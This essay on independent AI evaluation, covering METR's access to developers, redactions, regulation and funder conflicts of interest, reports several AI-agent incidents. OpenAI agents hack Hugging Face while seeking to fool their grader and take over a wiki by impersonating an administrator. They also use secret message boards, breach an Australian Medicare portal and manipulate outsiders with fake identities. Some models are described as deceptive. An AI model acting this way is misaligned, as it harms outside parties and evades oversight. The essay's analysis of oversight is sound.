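Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer invites them, and some models are never released. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release this year. METR staff also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that each company uses to monitor its AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

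In August, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

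That comes to about half a year of one person's time. Even at $1 million per researcher per year, the staff would have cost little more than $500,000. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That could pay for more than 100 such assessments, but it can't buy a second developer's agreement to open its files.

METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

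Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers need the evidence itself to judge whether the true figure is nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious concern, especially for anyone who worries that AI is already advancing too fast. METR has also had security problems this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. But Anthropic's concern only justifies keeping secrets from competitors and the public. Drug companies show their manufacturing methods to the Food and Drug Administration, which must keep them confidential.

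A second METR review shows why it matters who sees the private version. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, which METR also read, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and acknowledged that the real figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

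METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in October on the report's section about misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. It mostly agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. It wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These reviews are the best evidence in favour of voluntary access. The public learned about the gap between the two versions because Anthropic let METR read both. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based that conclusion on what it expects from future models.

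The arrangement is also growing. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The METR team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions.

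Companies sometimes consent to outside review without heavy redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, and METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the report could cover only companies that were willing to take part.

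Investigating an accident depends even more on the developer's goodwill, because the logs that investigators need could also be evidence in a lawsuit against the company. METR has published a brief independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face this summer. Hugging Face could search its own servers without asking OpenAI, but it would learn only what the agents did there, and little about why. After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can take the flight recorders and subpoena the airline. A donor could hire the same investigators but couldn't give them those powers.

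### Government testers also need permission

Publicly funded testers still need a developer's consent to test its models unless the law requires the developer to give them access. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, yet no British law obliges a developer to give it a model.

In September, Anthropic left the institute out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was a first for an Anthropic model. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described British fears that only the US government would get to review the most advanced AI.

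Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The explanation was "Because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute's large budget didn't help, because its access depended on the two companies and, in practice, on a foreign government.

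The hold didn't last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that the institute would again test the companies' models before release. By December another minister was telling MPs that the institute has strong relationships with developers and continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly point out that Britain regained access within weeks and without a new law. But it could lose access again just as easily, perhaps over a model that worries its testers more.

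Members of Parliament have had the same difficulty getting documents. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would address the company's stated worry about competitors, so a second refusal would need a different justification.

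UK House of Commons committees can order people to produce papers, but they have little means of punishing a refusal. When Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, refused to appear before one, the Commons only admonished him in 2019. Refusing a subpoena from the US Congress, by contrast, is a crime, and Steve Bannon, a former presidential adviser, spent four months in prison for it in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what the company knows. A subpoena would require no new law and almost no money.

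### Work that donors can only prepare

Private groups can write a safety standard long before any government adopts it. In September 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, described the basic components of a "responsible scaling policy", a developer's plan for adding safeguards as its models become more dangerous. By February 2025 METR could list broadly similar safety policies from at least eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Later that year California required the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy.

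This is a traditional handoff to the state, except that California took over the enforcement but not the cost. Before it did, a company that weakened or ignored its policy broke no AI-specific law. METR's drafting was probably necessary because it gave legislators something to copy, but it could never have bound a company that preferred to have no policy.

Donors can sometimes bring about agreements between states in much the same way. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for an international reserve of nuclear fuel, to give countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves. He required governments to contribute another $100 million in money or fuel, and they did. But the International Atomic Energy Agency still had to approve the reserve and Kazakhstan had to agree to host it, and the first fuel arrived only in 2019.

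An agreement to limit dangerous AI development would need inspectors that each government would admit and penalties that a private group couldn't impose. Britain has promised to put AI safety at the top of its agenda when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies. Philanthropists could pay researchers to work out how to inspect a data centre without stealing its secrets, but they can't guarantee that any country will let inspectors in.

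### What compulsion adds

Outside China, the European Union has the strongest powers now in force under a law written specifically for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's current rate, that would be $1.5 billion.

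The Commission has begun to use these powers. Its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations during tests. The office had already judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). METR or the British institute could only have asked again, whereas the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal request or giving a misleading answer.

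Formal investigations could open this month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the agents certainly reached. But the Act defines such a test as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack anyone.

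The Commission has a better argument under another part of the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe. If it fails, European regulators will have little power over models that companies use only internally, which METR has warned since early 2025 can also be dangerous.

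A government can also stop a model without a law specific to AI. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. According to Techdirt, the administration acted in response to a way around the models' safeguards that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

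No donor could have forced Anthropic's models offline, and many people think the government shouldn't have either. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) blames an old grudge of Trump's, though Techdirt is openly hostile to the decision, so its account should be read with some caution. Whatever the motive, officials used a power designed for other purposes, and no AI law specified what evidence they needed. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would make such a decision easier to challenge.

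American states have settled for weaker powers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. A donor could pay those employees' legal fees but couldn't guarantee their protection. The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe go further.

| Law or proposal | Status | What developers must do | Can officials stop a model? |
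|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, answer the Commission's requests | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | No |
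| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, accept liability for unintended actions that harm outsiders | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would change the burden on developers most, because they would have to wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to solving METR's problem, because it would put evaluators inside the company by law. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, and at Anthropic's recent pace, 18 months would bring roughly as much progress as three years used to.

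Fines also matter less than they may appear to. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat offence. A company could easily afford these fines, though one that dislikes bad publicity will probably obey the law anyway.

### Would a reporting duty have helped Australia?

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

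If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, officials in Canberra would have heard by early July at the latest under a 72-hour rule, about two months sooner than they did, and by mid-July under a 15-day rule. They could then have closed the gap in the portal, checked whether anyone else had used it, and told patients if necessary, though no reporting duty would have stopped the agent in June. If OpenAI discovered the breach only later, say, while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack, the gain would have been smaller, because the deadline under such rules runs from when the company learns of an incident.

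Existing laws would probably not have helped. SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Even if the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to tell Australia.

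Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but an agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but those reports go to the AI Office in Brussels.

A duty written with the Medicare case in mind would therefore cover any unauthorised access by a developer's agent, even if nobody was hurt, and would require the developer to tell the victim as well as its home regulator. It would also cover a case reported by Techdirt, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The agents imitated an administrator by changing one letter of the username to a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for months, and the public found out in September.

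Such a wide duty might bring officials too many trivial reports, but OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, which even a small office could handle.

British legislators have asked about the same gap. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting rules apply to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

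### What can restrain a developer without a law

Developers have sometimes held back models when no law required it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, weeks before its planned release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorised tasks. This is evidence that a company's own standards can lead it to give up a product even amid fierce competition.

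But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure. Outsiders know about this model because the company stopped it, but they can't tell how many models other companies released after similar results. OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so the delay was short. A company with no replacement and less money might decide differently.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has a safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, under terms that the foundation and the company gave to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. The foundation has this power because it controls OpenAI, not because it is rich, and the two attorneys general helped secure it. The foundation has no such power over Anthropic or Google.

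Insurers and customers can also impose conditions. For two decades, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have made shops follow common data security rules, without needing a legislature to act first. Shops that break the rules face financial penalties and can lose the ability to take card payments. Hospitals and banks could refuse to buy an AI model until an independent auditor had tested it, and donors could pay to develop the audit.

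Private pressure on AI developers works best for harms that fall on the customer or insurer. A hospital will care whether a model leaks its patients' records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Insurers also won't cover unlimited losses. They refused to cover the worst possible accidents at early nuclear power plants, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the industry's liability and arrange compensation. Private pressure would probably grow if the SAFE AI Act made AI developers liable for what their agents do to others, because the developers would then have more to insure.

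### Legal power needs skilled people

The Federal Aviation Administration had the authority to keep the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground. But it had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees, and its officials didn't fully understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. An AI regulator whose staff couldn't tell a good test from a bad one might also approve dangerous models and give the public false confidence in them.

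Skilled public testers can make serious mistakes too. Techdirt reports that during a cybersecurity test by Britain's institute, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people outside the test.

Donors can help prepare for regulation by paying to train the people a regulator will later hire and by funding nonprofits to develop tests that officials can use. If Congress created a regulator tomorrow, the agency would need much of the expertise that donors have already funded at places like METR. A donor who expects regulation therefore has a good reason to fund this work now, before a regulator has to hire in a hurry.

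Passing a law costs little compared with funding a research field. A reporting duty requires a few officials to read the reports and lawyers to pursue companies that don't send them. An office of 20 would cost $5 million a year at $250,000 a person. Licensing every advanced model would cost far more, perhaps $1 billion a year, though fees could cover much of it.

This supports Amodei's view that AI safety needs government authority more than it needs public money. It also means that the donors' wealth is no reason for legislators to put off a reporting duty. Even if the donors gave ten times as much, OpenAI would still be free to wait until September to tell Australia about a break-in in June.

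## Testing independence from the developers

Voluntary testing already relies on people paid by donors, and a future regulator would probably hire some of them. It therefore matters whether the donors' ties to AI companies affect the testers' judgement. A good test, from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust METR's assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict.

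Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks that question about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants developers to host outside testers who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the twelve qualify. Billionaires who invested in AI companies fund the charities that helped create these organisations, and staff move between all three. Few people would trust an inspector of BP and Shell who had similar ties to those companies. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a related charge against organisations that warn about AI's harms. The press has such ties too. Transformer, which has reported closely on Anthropic's donors, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

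These ties make bias possible but don't show that it has happened. The evidence to look for depends on how the money might have caused bias.

### How a developer's money could affect safety work

The simplest way a funder can depend on a developer is through its own wealth. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the charitable pools by about $3.6 billion, more than all the new safety money expected in a year in the middle case. A donor who plans to spend those shares on malaria nets will dislike the fall as much as one who plans to keep the money.

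Giving the shares away early only partly solves this. The Anthropic stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit was worth $500 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Anthropic's value has risen more than fivefold since February alone, so the stake is probably worth over $2 billion if nobody has sold it. The couple can't spend it on themselves, but a fall in the share price would leave less for causes they care about. If a funder with Anthropic shares dropped critics of Anthropic more often than critics of OpenAI, that would be a sign of bias.

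Grantees may own shares as well. Suppose a research group with a yearly budget of $10 million accepts $20 million of Anthropic shares and keeps them. If the group's report on a dangerous model lowered the share price by 5%, the group would lose $1 million, a tenth of its budget. American charities report large gifts of shares on their tax returns, but usually without naming the company, so anyone checking has to ask the charity. Researchers who used to work for a developer may also have kept shares, which only a personal disclosure would reveal.

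Donors also choose which research to fund, which can bias a whole field even if nobody publishes a false result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy this year. Transformer reports that he favours measures that let companies reduce risk without losing speed. Better tests for dangerous models fit that description, while research on how to enforce a ban doesn't. One could look for this influence by comparing what donors with AI shares fund to what other donors fund. The applications they reject would be better evidence, but funders rarely publish them.

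People who change jobs can take loyalties with them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs an evaluation group called Guidelight after advising OpenAI on policy and directing the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of, headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such careers are common partly because few people have the skills. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs staff who might otherwise work for developers, and must compete with the developers' pay. A career history is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be more worrying if evaluators often went easy on a company and then joined it.

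Self-censorship leaves the least evidence. Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, has written that many researchers feel they can share honest criticism of developers only with a few trusted people, and lists confidentiality agreements first among the reasons. METR's agreements for its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It has much better terms now. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects that its secrecy rules cover, so outsiders may not see everything that bears on its independence. Signs of self-censorship include criticisms that appear in a private draft but not in the published version, and staff who become much more critical after they leave.

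### Who investigated OpenAI's agents, and on whose terms

In July, around 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face instead. They were mostly looking for clues about how to fool the program that would grade them. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them as a METR contractor.

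*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR and Redwood Research published in 2026, says that OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation. OpenAI did provide free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators each spent six days at OpenAI. At $1 million per researcher per year, those 18 working days would cost roughly $70,000, less than a fifth of the value of what OpenAI provided. The free use couldn't cover salaries, but without it three people could hardly have got through about 1,300 very long transcripts.

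Coefficient Giving's part was less direct. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it helped Redwood get started and gave it the $36 million grant in November 2025. A heading in Stan's article calls this the grant that "bought the investigation". That overstates the grant's role, because Coefficient Giving made it eight months before the attack and METR ran the investigation. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though some of the same money may reach it through pooled funds.

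OpenAI had much more influence over the scope. It limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower period.) The date limits left out the agents' use of secret message boards during training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing another attack.

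The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI added the other, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, but also the one most likely to produce an excuse. The investigators found that the test had contributed, because perhaps 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

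METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's account, which they hadn't seen. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that nothing missing was important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions it points out. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and some changes to emphasis and tone. By contrast, METR says the companies in its earlier study of four developers could approve the release of private evidence but "had no editorial control".

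A footnote to the Hugging Face investigation is the best direct evidence of self-censorship. METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh result might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few organisations would admit this, but METR's own test is about this kind of detail, and a reasonable reader might trust the wording a little less after learning it.

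The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Using another company's model would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

Coefficient Giving has links to Anthropic through its main donors' stake in the company and Karnofsky. Cotra worked at Coefficient Giving for years before joining METR. Smith describes the funder as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

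Nothing published so far suggests that the investigators' links to Anthropic changed their findings. Since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, any bias from these links should have made the investigation harsher, but the investigators praised OpenAI's openness, and the only pressure they acknowledged would have made them gentler. OpenAI had the most to lose from a bias towards Anthropic, yet it chose these investigators and invited them back twice. By the third visit it had expanded their data from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, to about 1,300. A fairer test of their independence would be for the same people to investigate one of Anthropic's own incidents on the same terms.

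### What studies of other industries found

Medical researchers have measured the effects of funding in much more detail, because most drug trials declare who paid. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to show that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if half of independent trials favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored trials would.

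The usual measures of how well a trial was run didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can run a trial carefully and still make a favorable result more likely, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

Adding another funder may reduce a sponsor's influence on results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials that industry funded alone, and in 80% of the 106 that it funded with others. However, companies may prefer to fund their most promising trials alone, which would produce the same gap.

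The most extreme figures come from tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 to see whether an article's quality or its authors' affiliations predicted its conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

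That number is a ratio of odds, which looks much bigger than a ratio of probabilities when nearly everyone in one group agrees. Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Reviews by authors with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion, which is still a large difference. Three-quarters of all the reviews didn't disclose who had funded them.

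Studies of technology companies mostly show effects on what researchers study and whose work gets noticed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Research with industry ties tended to focus less on the effects of features that shape a whole platform and got more attention from policymakers and the press.

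*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. The citation gap doesn't prove bias, since companies may simply pick better researchers or pay for more computing, but it does mean that industry-funded work is more likely to get attention.

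How far this carries over to AI donors depends on the donor. A drug company chooses the trial and sells the product being tested. Among the new donors, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, is the closest match. The OpenAI Foundation is also close. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has essentially the same board as OpenAI. Critics contrast it with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug maker but has a fully independent board.

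Employees who give through donor-advised funds are further removed from the developer. They own shares, but they don't design the grantee's tests, and they may disagree with their employer. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI staff's political donations went against their own leaders' side and supported Anthropic's. This evidence is about elections, not research, but it shows that employees can use their money to oppose their company's position.

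The drug and tobacco figures therefore probably overstate how much employees' donations would change individual findings. The donations could influence the choice of topics as strongly as in social media research, because people who work together often share views about what matters. AI companies control the data as well as much of the money, an added problem that *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes for technology in general. A university can test a drug already on sale without asking the manufacturer, but it can't look inside an unreleased AI model.

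### Whether donors will neglect campaigns for restraint

Effective altruists have already argued about which topics the new money will favour. Transformer quotes a commenter on the EA Forum, a website where they discuss strategy, who expected donors in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them."

In a later discussion there about Anthropic's listing, another critic argued at length that donors from Anthropic would assume that researchers can solve alignment, that building more advanced models helps them do it, and that technical research reduces the danger more than protests, strict laws or treaties do. The critic predicted that groups that want to stop the race to superintelligence would get little money, and that funded researchers would end up reassuring the public on the industry's behalf.

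The person who started the discussion agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work, but still thought alignment research was worth funding, even if nobody can be sure the problem is solvable. That person urged individual donors to support lobbying groups instead of research charities.

Anthropic's staff have said little in response to the charge about advocacy. One employee joined the discussion only to warn readers against assuming that the company would go public. In a separate exchange about conflicts of interest, another employee said they didn't think owning shares affected their decisions much, and that the good the money could do was worth the conflict. They had considered irrevocably pledging all their shares to charity, mainly as a signal to others. Someone else objected to expecting safety researchers to give up their shares, because shares make up much of their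 pay and, without them, some would take jobs making models more powerful.

Grantmakers have a stronger reply, which is that American private foundations can't fund political campaigns and can fund very little lobbying, no matter which companies their donors own shares in. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged its outsized share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets." It estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own next AI safety grant, because many are projects it isn't well placed to fund. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, says Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests.

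The early evidence fits part of the critics' prediction. By March, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who support AI safety rules, and the company had given $20 million to Public First Action. But that money supports regulation, which Amodei also wants, rather than a halt.

A donor who owned no AI shares but thought a halt was unworkable would make the same choices, so the pattern doesn't show that wealth caused it. The five-year test in *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* would measure how far groups that want binding limits fall behind, but it wouldn't show why. The reason hardly matters to those groups, since they'd be short of money either way.

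The essay suggests government funding as a remedy. This would help with research on strict limits, but much less with campaigning, because American law bars agencies from using their budgets to lobby Congress and restricts what federal grantees can do with public money. A group that wants to shut down the AI industry will probably have to rely on donors with no stake in it.

### Whether governments are more independent

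Taxes don't depend on one company's share price, so a public funder avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But governments have other reasons to go easy on developers. Britain is investing in domestic AI companies through its Sovereign AI Unit, and CAISI is supposed to promote American AI as well as test it. The US government has also begun taking shares in technology companies, starting with about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If it took shares in an AI developer, it would have the same conflict as Anthropic's donors.

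Combining promotion and oversight in one agency has failed before. The US Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to encourage nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics complained for years that safety came second. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Minerals Management Service both inspected offshore oil rigs and collected billions of dollars in royalties from them, until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

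Governments also hire from developers and use their products. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's institute. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies their AI models for $1 for a year, which made it easier for officials to become dependent on those models. Public research funding can also include money from developers. The British institute's Alignment Project includes a grant from OpenAI, which the company's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes as support for independent research.

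Political leaders can also hold grudges. Just after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. A few months later the same administration imposed the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline. Whatever the reason for those controls, a harsh CAISI verdict on Anthropic, or a favorable one on a rival the White House liked, would now look political to many people.

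Public bodies have stronger rules for individuals. It's a crime for a US official to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver. David Sacks received waivers in 2025 that let him advise the president on AI while keeping some technology investments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves inspectors stationed at power plants after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. No comparable law covers a donor who owns Anthropic shares and pays a nonprofit to evaluate Anthropic.

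A government's bias can change with an election, while a shareholder's depends on how well the company is doing. This is a reason to have evaluators funded by each examine the same model. If a donor-funded group and a public institute in another country agree, their agreement is hard to attribute to the share price or to one government's politics. They may still share a worldview, since both hire from the same small field.

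### A checklist for funders and evaluators

The questions below apply to public bodies as well as private ones.

| Question | A reassuring answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the funder own shares in a developer? | No, or it is selling them on a published schedule | It keeps the shares and chooses who evaluates the company |
| Do the evaluator or its staff own any? | Staff own none, and the group sells donated shares on arrival | Nobody has asked |
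| Who steps aside when there is a conflict? | Someone without the conflict makes the decision | The rules cover junior staff but not the main donor or minister |
| How many funders are there? | The group could lose its largest funder and keep going for a year | One funder supplies more than half the budget |
| Who chose the questions and the data? | The evaluator, with any limits set by the company made public | The company picked both without saying so |
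| Can the evaluator publish its conclusions? | Yes, and it marks every redaction and explains the reason | The company can block or rewrite them |
| What does the company provide free? | The evaluator publishes the value of credits and other help | The evaluator couldn't work without help it doesn't disclose |
| Do staff move to and from the company? | They wait a set period before assessing or joining it | The lead evaluator is applying for a job there |
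| Does it treat rival companies alike? | It asks them the same questions and publishes comparable results | It criticises only one company |

METR does well on funding. It once accepted donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its budget, but it now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer. The ban doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also takes money from the British institute and has a contract with the EU AI Office, so no single kind of funder controls its income. It is weaker on redaction and free credits.

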